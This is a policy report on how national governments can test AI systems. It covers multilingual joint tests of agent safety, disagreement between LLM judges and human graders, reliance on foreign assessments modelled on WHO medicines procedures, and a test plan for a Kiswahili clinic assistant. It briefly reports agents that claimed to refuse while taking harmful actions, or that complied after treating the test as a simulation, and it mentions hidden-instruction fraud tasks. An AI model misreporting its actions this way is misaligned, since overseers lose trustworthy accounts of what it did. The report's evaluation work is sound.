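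The larger model passed 33 to 57 percent of tasks, depending on the language, with a mean of 46 percent. The smaller model passed 14 to 35 percent, with a mean of 23 percent. Several national teams published overall figures for their own language.

| Language | Larger, closed model (% passed) | Smaller, open-weight model (% passed) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57.1 | 24.4 |
| French | 51 | 35 |
| Kiswahili | 50.6 | 19.9 |
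| Hindi | 48 | 26 |
| Farsi | 47.4 | 20.5 |
| Korean | 39.5 | 20.4 |

The larger model did best in English, but the smaller one was safer in French, and slightly safer in Hindi, than in English. A two-point gap is only about three tasks, so many of the gaps could be chance. The larger model's Korean score was almost 20 points below its English one, which is harder to dismiss as chance. Even the English baseline for the larger model varied by team, with the Canadian, Korean and French teams reporting 57.1, 59.5 and 60 percent, perhaps because they treated unclassifiable runs differently.

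The pass rate is also a poor measure of safety because it partly depends on competence. An agent that could not use its tools failed an innocent task even if it did no harm, and about 30 percent of innocent tasks in English ended in such execution failures. Incompetence could also limit the damage from a harmful task. Agents that went along with harmful requests often completed them in English but only partly in Farsi, because they struggled with the translated tools. The Canadian team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

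An agent's final message did not always describe accurately what it had done. Some agents warned that a task was harmful and then carried it out. Others started a harmful action and then told the user they had refused. Graders therefore had to read the whole record of actions, and a ministry would have to do the same with its own agent. A few agents treated the test as a simulation, which may have made them more willing to comply.

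Singapore and South Korea dealt with the scoring problem in a smaller exercise the following year. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested three agents on 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee or processing a refund, with no attacker. They scored correctness and safety separately, using 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria per task. If an agent never reached the step where it could leak data, they marked the criterion "not applicable" instead of giving credit for safety. No agent was fully correct and fully safe throughout. Agents often finished the job but opened data they did not need or sent information to the wrong people.

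### How often LLM judges disagreed with people

LLM judges would save a small team a lot of work, so their error rate matters. In February 2025 the LLM judge disagreed with human graders on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages. The rates were 18.9 percent in Japanese, 15.0 in Telugu, 10.6 in Mandarin, 8.9 in Farsi, 8.3 in French and 6.7 in Korean.

Disagreement was higher in the agent tests. It ranged from 15 to 36 percent across languages for the larger judge, averaging about 23 percent, and from 23 to 41 percent for the smaller one, averaging about 28 percent. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Judging a long series of actions is harder than judging one answer, but that may not explain the whole increase. The February graders could see the judge's verdict while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree with it, whereas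 in July the organisers kept the verdicts off the main grading sheet.

A low rate of disagreement between the judge and human graders can hide a serious problem, as the Japanese results for the 400 MLCommons prompts show. The graders found 81 of one model's answers unacceptable, and the judge missed 40 of them. They found 30 of the other model's answers unacceptable, and the judge missed 19. Because the judge raised no false alarms, it disagreed with the graders on only 10 percent of the first model's answers and 5 percent of the second's, yet it missed about half of the first model's unacceptable answers and nearly two thirds of the second's.

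Such errors can change which agent looks better, and so lead an official who relies on the judge to pick the wrong one. On the 25 innocent agent tasks in English, human graders passed one agent 68 percent of the time and the other 28 percent. One of the judges passed the first agent 68 percent of the time and the second 72 percent.

In the February exercise, the judge erred most often on answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway, and it tended to treat the warning as sufficient. It also missed refusals in Farsi unless they came at the start of an answer, and recorded no refusal for a Kiswahili answer that began with "Sorry, I can't". Judges were usually too lenient, but in July both graded Mandarin answers more strictly than the human graders did, so a ministry could not apply the same correction to every language.

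Human reviewers probably caused some of the disagreement. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds on a second reading. In February, Telugu and Farsi had only one grader each, with nobody to check their work.

### How the settings changed the scores

The cybersecurity tests were meant to find out which settings change an agent's score. The EU's AI Office, the UK and Australia ran them, and the Network published the results to accompany its July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Two models, which Seah and colleagues call E and F, tried to find hidden texts by solving hacking puzzles on practice computers. Forty puzzles came from Cybench, a professional-level benchmark, and 79 came from InterCode, which is easier.

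The choice of benchmark affected the scores most. In one comparison, Model E solved 67.5 percent of InterCode tasks but only 10.5 percent of Cybench tasks, while Model F solved 56.5 percent of InterCode and 8.2 percent of Cybench. A press release that quoted only one benchmark could make either model seem quite dangerous or nearly harmless.

**Attempts.** On about half of the InterCode puzzles (39 of 79 for Model E and 45 of 79 for Model F), the agent succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. An agent that succeeds three times in ten scores 30 percent on average, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Evaluators therefore have to state whether they are reporting the average success rate or the share of puzzles solved at least once. More attempts made the average more certain, but the benefit levelled off after about five.

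A token limit caps how many tokens, or pieces of text, a model can read and write, and so how long it can work. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, and most of the gains came before 1 million. Model E reached the lower limit on about 81 percent of its failed Cybench attempts, but it had mostly been repeating itself, so extra tokens did not help. Model F tended to give up early. A more capable model might benefit from the extra tokens, and UK AISI warns that too low a limit could then lead testers to underestimate its ability.

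The **temperature** setting controls how random a model's output is. According to the detailed analysis, Model E got worse as the temperature rose, while Model F hardly changed. The report's list of key findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI's summary repeats the swap. The detailed version is more credible because its charts and statistics both show that Model E's scores fell. In the fraud and leakage tests, South Korea varied the temperature from 0 to 1 and found no significant effect on the larger agent.

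Removing one of the agents' tools or rewording their instructions made little difference overall, but faulty test computers may have had a larger effect. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 percent of Model F's failed runs and 13 percent of Model E's. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which ruined four of ten attempts. Most of these puzzles could still be solved, but a broken test makes a model look less capable than it is, and officials could wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

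### What Kenya contributed

Kenya covered Kiswahili in both exercises, grading the answers and writing up the results. In July 2025 it also translated the tasks, wrote ten new ones on fraud along with the simulated tools they required, and helped analyse the cybersecurity runs. The same four people appear to have represented Kenya both times, judging by the lists of contributors, which group names by country but don't label the groups.

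The Kenyan fraud tasks covered phishing and impersonation, and some involved the phone company Safaricom and its mobile-money service, M-Pesa. For the Hindi version, Singapore's team replaced these with the Indian equivalents, Airtel and Airtel Money. A few changes made a task that Kenya wrote for its own conditions useful in another country.

A Kenyan ministry could act on the warnings in the Kiswahili results. The smaller model refused none of the 29 harmful requests for sensitive information, and the larger one refused only six. The larger model also agreed to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had consented. By the Kenyan team's count, the LLM judges disagreed with its graders about 40 percent of the time. The team recommends investing in graders who are fluent in Kiswahili.

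This was a substantial contribution from a small team, but Singapore made much of it possible. It ran the models, supplied the software, wrote the grading guide and built spreadsheets that calculated the scores. Kenya mainly needed fluent speakers with enough technical knowledge to follow an agent's actions. Its participation doesn't show that it could test a frontier model by itself. Even Australia, a richer member, drew on five outside research groups and companies, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A low-capacity country could likewise recruit linguists and programmers from its universities.

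### Whether such tests can certify a model

The samples are too small to certify any model as safe. An agent that passes all *n* tasks in a test could still have a true failure rate above zero. The usual upper limit on that rate is the value *p* at which a perfect score would occur only one time in twenty, so that (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For 156 tasks, *p* is about 2 percent, so an agent with a perfect score could still fail about 200 times in 10,000 such requests. The larger model passed all 13 Kiswahili fraud tasks that contained a hidden instruction, but with so few tasks its true failure rate could be as high as 21 percent.

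Even these figures are generous, because the formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample of what users will ask. The organisers took most of the tasks from public benchmarks, simulated the tools and ran each model once per language. They also used a simple agent with few guardrails, whereas a ministry would buy a complete product with its own filters and instructions. The published scores are anonymous, so a ministry that already runs Gemma 2 cannot tell which of the February results apply to that model.

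The exercises were more successful at aligning methods. Nine members applied common instructions to very different languages. In February, more than 80 percent of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the models' answers, not from graders applying the rules differently. The members also corrected mistakes between rounds, for instance by adding a second judge and recording hallucinations separately from safety failures.

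These findings don't show whether the language gap persists in the models on sale in late 2026. It may have narrowed with better training or widened as the models became more fluent. To find out, a ministry would have to test the current model in its own language. It can start with the February prompts, which Singapore has published with its Moonshot software. A bad score would be a useful warning, but a good score would prove little because the prompts are public and the model may have been trained on them.

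## Common standards and relying on another country's assessment

A ministry that cannot run a full evaluation may have to decide how much of a foreign one applies at home. Take a hypothetical clinic assistant, a chat system built on a frontier model. A health worker types in a patient's symptoms, and the system suggests questions to ask, warns of danger signs and drafts a referral letter. Evaluators in a rich country tested it in English, as a tool for hospital doctors, and reported that it answered 88 percent of medical questions correctly. A health ministry in East Africa now wants nurses in rural clinics to use it in Swahili.

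### What has to match

The ministry first needs to know what the evaluators measured, because a report could use "medical ability" to describe different skills. A multiple-choice exam measures how well a model recalls medical facts, but a nurse needs the assistant to recognize, from a few hurried lines, that a feverish child should go to hospital today.

The exact version matters too. Companies update models, sometimes without changing the product's name, and the same model can perform differently depending on the provider. A provider may store the parameters less precisely to save money, or limit how much text the model can read at once. Settings can also change scores, as temperature did for one model in the joint cybersecurity tests.

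Scores also depend on how answers are graded. One panel of doctors may accept an answer that another marks as incomplete, and evaluators may count repeated attempts differently. If the report leaves out these details, the ministry cannot tell whether the assistant is better than a rival that scored 80 percent or had an easier test.

*Best Practice*, the Seoul meeting guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring criteria and graders for the models they compare. It recommends keeping the prompt constant to test how models respond to fixed instructions, but says evaluators may need a different prompt for each model to find the best it can do. Two countries can therefore use different prompts and still get comparable results, as long as both were looking for the best performance and describe how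 they looked for it.

### The Network's guide, step by step

The guide is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that software can grade, often with an LLM judge. They start from the purpose of the test, then define the "measurement construct", the specific ability they want to measure. For example, "recognises when a child under five needs urgent referral" is specific enough to test, while "medical ability" is too vague. They note what the definition excludes, measure separate skills separately, and explain why the chosen tasks reflect the ability in real use. The purpose determines which errors matter most. In a clinic, missing a very sick child is worse than referring a healthy one, so evaluators would give more weight to recall, the share of true cases that the system identifies.

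Next, evaluators choose the tests. Inspect and Moonshot, the free tools from the UK and Singapore, come with many public benchmarks installed. Evaluators read some of the questions and check that there are enough of them, that they vary, and that the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. They also check the difficulty, because a benchmark can't distinguish between the best models if they all score very high on it, in which case it is called "saturated". The Network wants evaluators to decide separately whether to grade automatically, because automatic grading can push them towards whatever a machine scores easily. For example, multiple-choice questions are easy to grade but don't resemble the way nurses describe patients.

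Evaluators then write a protocol for putting the questions to the model and scoring the answers. The conditions should be as close to real use as the budget allows. If the evaluators want to adjust the prompts and settings to bring out the model's ability, they first divide the questions into three groups that do not overlap. With 200 questions, they might use two to five to explore how the model behaves, 140 to 160 to tune the prompts, and 40 to 60 for the final score. These proportions are a starting point, and a very large set needs a smaller share for tuning. If evaluators tune on the questions they use for the final score, they will find prompts that suit those questions, and the score will be too high. The Network calls this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

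Evaluators record the settings as they go, including the provider, how much reasoning the model does before it answers, and whether its safeguards were on. They ask each question several times because answers can vary even at a temperature of zero. If an LLM judge grades the answers, people check a representative sample of its grades.

Evaluators take the same care with the evaluation software. They number each version of the test so that anyone can trace a result to the code that produced it. They start with small runs to catch faults before the full run, and they keep complete logs of the model's answers and the judge's verdicts, not only the average score.

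Finally, they read the logs for errors, especially the logs of failed tasks. A model may have misinterpreted an instruction, searched for the answers online or shown signs of detecting that it was being tested. If its score is far below the developer's own figure, the evaluators may have installed it badly or used a provider that runs it poorly.

A ministry that never runs a test can still use the guide to question a foreign report. It can ask whether the final questions stayed unseen during tuning, whether people checked the judge, and which model version and provider the evaluators used. The guide is less helpful to evaluators with little money, because the Network leaves open what they should do first and whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

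### What the guide leaves out

The guide covers existing automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It does not explain how to write a new test. The ministry would need that guidance if nobody has written a test for rural clinics in Kiswahili. The guide also excludes red-teaming, AI agents, tests that need specialists, and tests of how a model tends to behave. The ministry would need other guidance if the clinic assistant could book appointments or order drugs by itself.

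"Human uplift" studies, which measure whether people do a task better with AI than without it, are also excluded. These studies come closest to measuring what the ministry wants to know. An assistant can answer exam questions well without making nurses better at choosing which patients to refer, perhaps because they ignore its warnings or trust its mistakes.

The guide also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it provides no pass mark. Two ministries could receive the same well-made report and reasonably make different decisions. A clinic with a doctor on call might accept an error rate that would be too high for a clinic where a nurse works alone.

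Most of the guidance concerns models, but the ministry is buying a system. After the San Diego meeting, UK AISI reported that the Network's members agreed on the need to evaluate systems but not yet on how to do it.

### NIST, ISO/IEC and the EU code

The Network based its guide on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2, which NIST published in January 2026 and opened to comments until the end of March. NIST describes the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft is voluntary and covers the same kind of test as the Network's guide, but one of its three parts deals with analysing and reporting results, so it fills some of the gap on interpretation. NIST considers these tests particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but accepts that they cannot meet every objective.

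NIST AI 800-3 uses results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks to show how a different statistical method can often measure the uncertainty in a score more precisely. NIST released a further draft in August. It sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to *NIST seeks comments on new AI evaluation framework* (2026) from ANSI, the American standards institute. A tailored assessment suits the clinic assistant better than a general benchmark does, but it requires more skill.

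The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish standards that companies often cite when they sell AI. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and handling of risk. A certificate means that an auditor found that the company's management system met the standard, not that anyone tested the clinic assistant.

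Medical device regulators already distinguish between auditing a manufacturer and reviewing its product. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) describes a regulator whose law let it recognise foreign audits under ISO 13485, the quality-management standard for device makers, but not foreign reviews of a product's technical file. The regulator accepted the audits and shortened its own product reviews while it worked on changing the law. A ministry could likewise accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence about an AI supplier and still ask for test results on the product.

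Companies can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the Commission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code may indicate what other countries will come to expect.

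The code requires a model evaluation to have three qualities, which the Network lists in a footnote to its guide. Internal validity means the result reflects what the model can do, not a fault in the test. External validity means the result holds in real conditions. Reproducibility means someone else could repeat the work and get much the same answer. A ministry could apply all three to any report. But a result that holds for European users may not hold for Kenyan nurses, and the code covers the model underneath the clinic assistant, not the assistant itself.

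Even if a developer has signed the code, outsiders may not have tested its model. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions from the requirement for independent external evaluation. A company is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator. The ministry should ask the company whether it used either exemption.

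### Reliance and recognition

Standards make a foreign result easier to understand, but a government still has to decide what legal weight to give it. Under reliance, a regulator gives significant weight to another authority's assessment but makes its own decision and stays responsible for it. Under recognition, it accepts the other authority's decision with little or no further review, because it has evidence that the other's requirements satisfy its own. Recognition is mutual when both sides do this. Australia and the United Kingdom, for example, accept some of each other's certificates for medical devices.

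Many arrangements fall between a full review and recognition. Singapore offers a shorter review for devices that a listed foreign regulator has already approved, and can ask for more information. Brazil does something similar, but the device must be essentially identical to the one approved abroad. Regulators can also divide the work. Several accept a single audit of a device factory, so the manufacturer does not need one for each country.

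A low-capacity country can rely on another country's assessments because the arrangement can be one-sided. Australia's regulator keeps a list of foreign authorities whose decisions it will use, and those authorities need not do anything in return. IMDRF advises regulators to check first whether public information is enough, since agreements to exchange confidential reports take time and the other side may decline. The country may not need a new law either, because under World Health Organization (WHO) guidance quoted by IMDRF, a regulator may interpret existing rules to allow reliance if nothing in the law forbids it.

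The relying country has to know what the other authority examined. In one of IMDRF's examples, a regulator with four risk classes for devices wants to rely on a regulator with three. It compares the two systems and finds that the other regulator does not register low-risk devices, so it relies only on decisions about the riskier ones. Similarly, if the clinic assistant counted as a low-risk office tool in its home country, its legal sale there would not be evidence that it is medically safe.

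Recognition is hardly possible for frontier models yet, because safety institutes mostly publish findings and do not license products, but reliance needs only a credible assessment. The clinic assistant may fall under existing health law, since IMDRF's definition of a medical device includes software intended for diagnosis. A country that uses this definition may already have a regulator with the power to demand evidence.

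### How medicines regulators share their work

WHO's prequalification programme is the most developed system of this kind. It reviews a product's technical file, inspects the manufacturer and considers test results. Countries without strong regulators depend on it, and large buyers such as UNICEF use it to decide what to purchase.

A prequalified medicine still needs approval in each country where it goes on sale. Since 2013, regulators have been able to use WHO's collaborative registration procedure to avoid repeating the work. WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines* sets out the steps:

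1. The company applies to the national regulator with the same technical file that WHO approved, declares any differences, and allows WHO to share its findings.
2. WHO gives named staff at the regulator access to its assessment, inspection and test results through a secure website. These staff promise to keep them confidential.
3. The regulator decides within 90 days, without a full assessment or factory inspection of its own, and informs WHO and the company within another 30.

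WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for medical products* gives the target as 90 working days, or about four months. Participation is voluntary, and the regulator can refuse the product. Small differences are acceptable where local labelling rules require them, according to *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry*. A parallel procedure covers medicines that a strict national or regional regulator has approved. EMA's *WHO collaborative procedure for registering medicines through reliance* explains that companies using it can share full, unpublished reports from the European Medicines Agency.

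By December 2025, 69 national regulators and the Caribbean Community had joined the procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines. WHO's annual report, *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026), lists 1,712 registrations across all product types since the start, including 198 in 2025.

These registrations have been quick. The first 215 took a median of 79 days, including the time that companies took, according to WHO slides from 2017. In 2025 Zambia approved lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV infection, in 12 working days, and Zimbabwe did so in 18. *An overview of WHO Prequalification*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, conservatively estimates that national approval takes two years without the procedure.

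Reliance may not account for the whole difference. Companies choose which products to enter, probably favoring those with strong files and waiting buyers. The two-year figure is also an estimate, not a measurement of similar products that went through the ordinary process. An older study, *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, found that products typically took four to seven years to reach the last of 20 sub-Saharan countries, but it counted from the first application anywhere and so included several rounds of approval. Still, WHO also saved time when it relied on other regulators. GHTC's *New report credits WHO with reforms that accelerate access to health innovations* describes an analysis of two dozen products, in which prequalification took an average of six months for products that a strict regulator had already approved and 17 months for the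 others.

Reliance can also build skill. Zimbabwe's regulators took part in WHO assessments and inspections, according to *Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions*, and staff in every participating country can study WHO's full reports. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) advises regulators to spend the effort they save on work that nobody abroad can do, such as watching for harm after a product goes on sale.

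However, a shared assessor can become a weak point. WHO's regulation and prequalification department lost 35 experienced staff in its 2025 reorganisation, after cuts in foreign aid. An assessor's mistake can also spread to every country that relies on its assessment.

### Where the comparison with medicines fails

A tablet approved in one country is chemically the same in another, and its maker needs permission to change it, whereas an AI company can replace the model behind a product overnight. Regulators have also used reliance to approve changes to medicines already on the market. WHO reports that most of these approvals finished within six months, compared with several years by the usual route. But an AI company could release more than one new model in six months, so the regulator might approve a version that was no longer on sale.

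Medicines also work in much the same way across countries, with some exceptions, because human bodies are similar. An AI system's behavior depends on what people type, and in the joint tests, safeguards and competence varied with the language. Its effects also depend more than a medicine's on how people use it. A doctor may treat the assistant's suggestion as a second opinion, while a nurse with no doctor nearby may follow it.

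No organization does for AI what WHO does for drugs. The Network publishes methods and joint results, but it does not inspect developers, approve products or send full reports to national regulators. Drug companies cooperate with WHO because they cannot sell without national approval and because large buyers look for prequalified products. AI companies can already sell in most countries without any approval, so they have less reason to hand over a confidential file. Ministries could give them a reason by buying AI systems as a group and accepting only those with a full independent report.

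### When to accept a foreign result

The features of the medicines system that apply best to AI are that the product must be the same one the other country assessed and that the relying regulator can read the full assessment. A ministry could make both of these conditions for relying on another country's assessment of an AI system, and add others where AI differs from medicines.

| Condition | What the ministry checks | If the condition fails |
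|---|---|---|
| Same version | The model, provider, built-in instructions and reference documents match the product on offer | Treat all results as out of date until the supplier shows what changed |
| Same safeguards | The filters and refusal settings in the test match those in the product | Test refusals again; results on the model's ability may still hold |
| Similar users and task | The language, the users' training and what they do with the answers are alike | Test again whatever depends on the difference |
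| Independent assessor | The supplier did not choose the questions, grade the answers or control publication | Ask someone else to repeat a sample |
| Full report available | The ministry can read the methods, settings, failures and uncertainty | Treat the result as a claim by the supplier |

Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. Their results may be sound, but they describe the model without safeguards, not the filtered product that nurses would use. A supplier may also have loosened the filters for medical customers so that the assistant can discuss overdoses.

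The last condition may require the supplier's help. WHO needs a company's consent before it shares a file, and a ministry could require the same consent as a term of purchase. The Network's members agree that a report should describe each evaluation separately and give the main findings in words non-specialists can follow, so the ministry can reasonably expect more than a single score.

### Sorting the clinic assistant's results

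Suppose the ministry has the full report and confirms that the assessor was independent and that the version and safeguards are the same. Only the language, users and task differ. The ministry can then sort the results by how much each depends on those differences.

| Result from abroad | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the underlying model could help plan a cyberattack | Accept | The ability belongs to the model, and an attacker can write in English |
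| Whether outsiders can break into the supplier's servers | Accept with checks | The finding holds if the ministry will use the same servers and login system |
| Whether the assistant calculates doses correctly | Accept with checks | Arithmetic carries over, but drug names, available strengths and national guidelines may not |
| Whether it recognises danger signs in written cases | Test again | Nurses will describe symptoms in Kiswahili, with local expressions and less detail |
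| Whether it refuses unsafe requests and protects patient records | Test again | Safeguards that work in English may fail in Kiswahili |
| Whether it improves users' decisions | Test again | The original users were doctors with laboratories and colleagues nearby |

For the dose results, a local pharmacist could compare the test cases with the national drug list and rerun those that involve different products. This takes far less work than a new test. The three results in the last rows need Kiswahili test cases and people who can judge the answers.

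The product's design could change which group a result belongs to. If the assistant translated a nurse's message into English, worked in English and translated its reply back, the English results on danger signs would be more useful. The ministry could then concentrate on checking the translation, including for serious errors such as the mistranslation of "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

The ministry can't place the 88 percent score in any of the groups until it knows what kind of questions were used. If they came from an English medical exam, the score is a reason to take the product seriously, but not enough reason to use it in a clinic. Any result the ministry accepts should expire if the supplier changes the model or its safeguards, and the ministry should then sort the results again.

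### Whose priorities the standards carry

Critics say common standards reflect the priorities of the states that write them. NIST says the US centre will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. The centre also influences the details, since the Network took its guide's design principles from the American draft. Only one of the Network's ten members is African.

Others want a different forum to write the standards. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a system centred on the United Nations, with widely accepted standards as soon as possible. That would include the countries now outside the Network, but the proposal has its own national slant. Its writing group came from the conference and Chinese institutions, and the paper criticises export controls while praising China's initiatives. Specialists, most of whom work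 in a few countries, would also still have to write the detailed test methods.

National priorities matter more in choosing which harms to test for and how much risk to accept than in setting rules for how to run the tests. For example, keeping the final questions separate from those used for tuning protects a Kenyan ministry as well as an American one. The Network chose automated tests of ability for its first guide, but a health ministry whose nurses work alone might have started with translation errors or missed referrals.

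Supporters of common standards reply that separate standards would hurt small countries most. A company will run an extra test to keep access to the European market, but it may not do so for a country that buys a few hundred licences. That country would then get the product late, without the test, or not at all. Medicines provide some evidence for this. *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines* attributes part of the long wait in poorer countries to separate mandatory reviews, each with its own process. Separate formats would also make it harder for a small team to compare reports, while a large agency would have the resources to redo the work.

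The reply is convincing on methods and reporting, but countries can share those and still test for different harms or set different pass marks. They also don't have to choose one bloc's standards. IMDRF notes that regulators can rely on one another without making their rules uniform, and Australia accepts evidence from several foreign authorities. A low-capacity country could accept American, European or Chinese reports that meet its conditions, and add a short list of local tests that every supplier must pass. It could also offer those tests to others, as Kenya did with its fraud tasks.

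## How a small national team can test a system itself

The health ministry could not rely on foreign evidence for three things: how the assistant handles danger signs described in Kiswahili, how it handles unsafe requests and patient records, and whether it improves nurses' decisions. About five people could test much of this themselves. Suppose the team has a lead official with a say in the purchase, a programmer, a statistician and two clinicians who speak Kiswahili. They would take nine steps:

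1. Rank the government's AI systems by the harm they could do.
2. Collect foreign evidence on the system at the top of the list.
3. List the questions that the evidence leaves unanswered.
4. Write test cases for those questions with native speakers and practitioners.
5. Run the cases through the product.
6. Check the grading.
7. Decide, using limits set before the test.
8. Write conditions into the purchase contract.
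9. Monitor the system, and test it again when it changes.

All the figures for the clinic assistant are invented.

### Choosing what to test

Much of this procedure follows IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's regulator for digital technology and media. IMDA suggests ranking risks by severity and likelihood. Failures are more severe if they affect people's health or life chances, reach vulnerable people, or spread to connected systems. They are more likely if nobody checks the output, if there is too much of it to check, or if users can type whatever they like. A ministry could rank three systems like this:

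| System | Severity | Likelihood | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic assistant | High, because a missed danger sign can kill | High, because nurses type freely and often work alone | Test first |
| Chatbot on benefit rules | Medium, because people may miss payments | High, because nobody reviews its answers | Test next |
| Tool that summarises staff meetings | Low | Medium, because those present can correct it | Basic checks only |

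AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a Singapore project that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 testing firms. The participants tolerated fewer errors in a clinical product than in a customer-service chatbot.

IMDA works through the example of a medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories and advises on how urgently they need care. IMDA treats inaccuracy and bias as the main risks, and worries less about data leakage and manipulation because only staff use the chatbot. That reasoning may not hold in a rural clinic where several nurses share a phone, so the ministry keeps leakage of patient records on its list.

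### Starting with a cheap test

A small team can avoid a lot of work by starting with a test that is easy to run. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) is about how much testing EU regulators can fairly require of AI companies, but its main suggestion also works for a ministry short of staff. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science refers evaluators with few resources to the paper. The paper suggests that evaluators begin with something simple, such as multiple-choice questions, and move to more demanding tests only if the result is unclear or worrying, or if the test is too easy for the AI system to be informative.

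Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with the risk that a criminal uses a model to find unknown flaws in open-source software. One test, HonestCyberEval, shows the model which lines of code contain the flaw. A model that clearly fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in real conditions, so the evaluators may be able to stop. If the model succeeds, that is only a weak sign of danger because it had so much help, and the evaluators could move on to BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work, or CyberGym, which has more flaws of more kinds and appears to cost the most.

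A failed easy test counts against the clinic assistant, because the ministry wants the product to have the ability being tested. The team writes 40 messages that describe textbook danger signs and runs each one five times to see how much the answers vary. If the assistant mishandled 12 of the 40 on the first run, its true failure rate on such messages would probably be between 16 and 44 percent, and the ministry could reject it without further testing. If it passed, the team would still need to run the harder test.

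### Writing the cases

Mougan and colleagues say a useful evaluation should be realistic, sensitive to differences in performance, specific to the risk, and rigorous. To meet these criteria, the Kiswahili test could have 20 nurses from different clinics each write 20 messages about different imaginary patients, in the words they would use on a busy day, including misspellings and bits of English. The cases would range from obvious to difficult, so the test can distinguish a fair product from a good one. Each case would require a decision about urgent referral, the risk the ministry cares about. The two clinicians would agree on the right decision for every case before anyone sees the assistant's answers.

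Of the 400 patients, 300 need urgent referral and 100 do not. Without the 100, an assistant that sent everyone to hospital would get a perfect score.

The nurses also write 300 requests for another patient's record. Some are blunt and others sound reasonable, such as a message from someone claiming to be the patient's sister. The patients are invented, so the test exposes no real data, and the programmer can search the answers for details from their records.

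IMDA strongly encourages custom test sets for specialised products. It describes a test of CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks WhatsApp messages for scams. The testing firm, Advai, got a quick first impression from public collections of attacks, including 300 prompts from one and 100 from another. It then used 386 prompts that people had written for CheckMate, which proved essential for finding weaknesses specific to the service.

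A language model can produce more cases from a small set written by people. IMDA considers this a practical option when data are scarce, but the new cases tend to repeat the patterns and omissions of the originals. The team could use them to try different spellings or phrasings, but should not count them as new patients.

The team could also invite ten nurses to spend a day trying to confuse the assistant in long conversations, which a fixed list of messages can't imitate. IMDA says this kind of red-teaming can replace a benchmark if an organisation cannot afford to build one. The nurses may find kinds of failure that the team had not thought to include, but the exercise does not produce a failure rate, because they are deliberately trying to make the assistant fail.

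### How many cases are enough

If a fraction *p* of *n* independent answers fail, the standard error of that fraction is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the usual 95 percent margin of error. For example, 40 failures in 400 answers is a failure rate of 10 percent, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points and a margin of about ±2.9 points, so the true rate is plausibly between 7 and 13 percent.

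When nothing fails, this formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. The team can instead use the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n*. This rule is a shortcut for the formula used earlier for the joint tests, (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. If the assistant refuses all 300 requests for patient records, it could still comply with nearly 1 percent of similar requests.

| Independent cases | 95% margin if 10% fail | Upper limit if none fail |
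|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±8.3 points | 6% |
| 100 | ±5.9 points | 3% |
| 200 | ±4.2 points | 1.5% |
| 400 | ±2.9 points | 0.75% |
| 1,600 | ±1.5 points | 0.2% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many test cases. IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Tests of this size can identify a bad product, but they leave a lot of doubt about a fairly good one.

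Running the same case again adds less information than writing a new one. An assistant that misreads a local expression for convulsions will probably misread it on every run. Statisticians allow for this with a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if repeated answers to a case are no more alike than answers to different cases, and 1 if they always agree. With *m* runs of each case, the effective number of answers is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Suppose the team runs its 400 cases three times and *ρ* is 0.6. The 1,200 answers then give about as much information as 545 independent ones. At a 10 percent failure rate, the margin of error is ±2.5 points, compared with ±1.7 for 1,200 separate cases.

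The same problem arises if one nurse writes all the messages, because they will share her vocabulary and her idea of a typical patient, so the team recruits 20 writers. Repeated runs still show whether a nurse who asks the same question twice would get different advice. IMDA suggests that a team with little money run the full set once and repeat a smaller group, such as the cases with borderline answers.

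### Whether a smaller test would do

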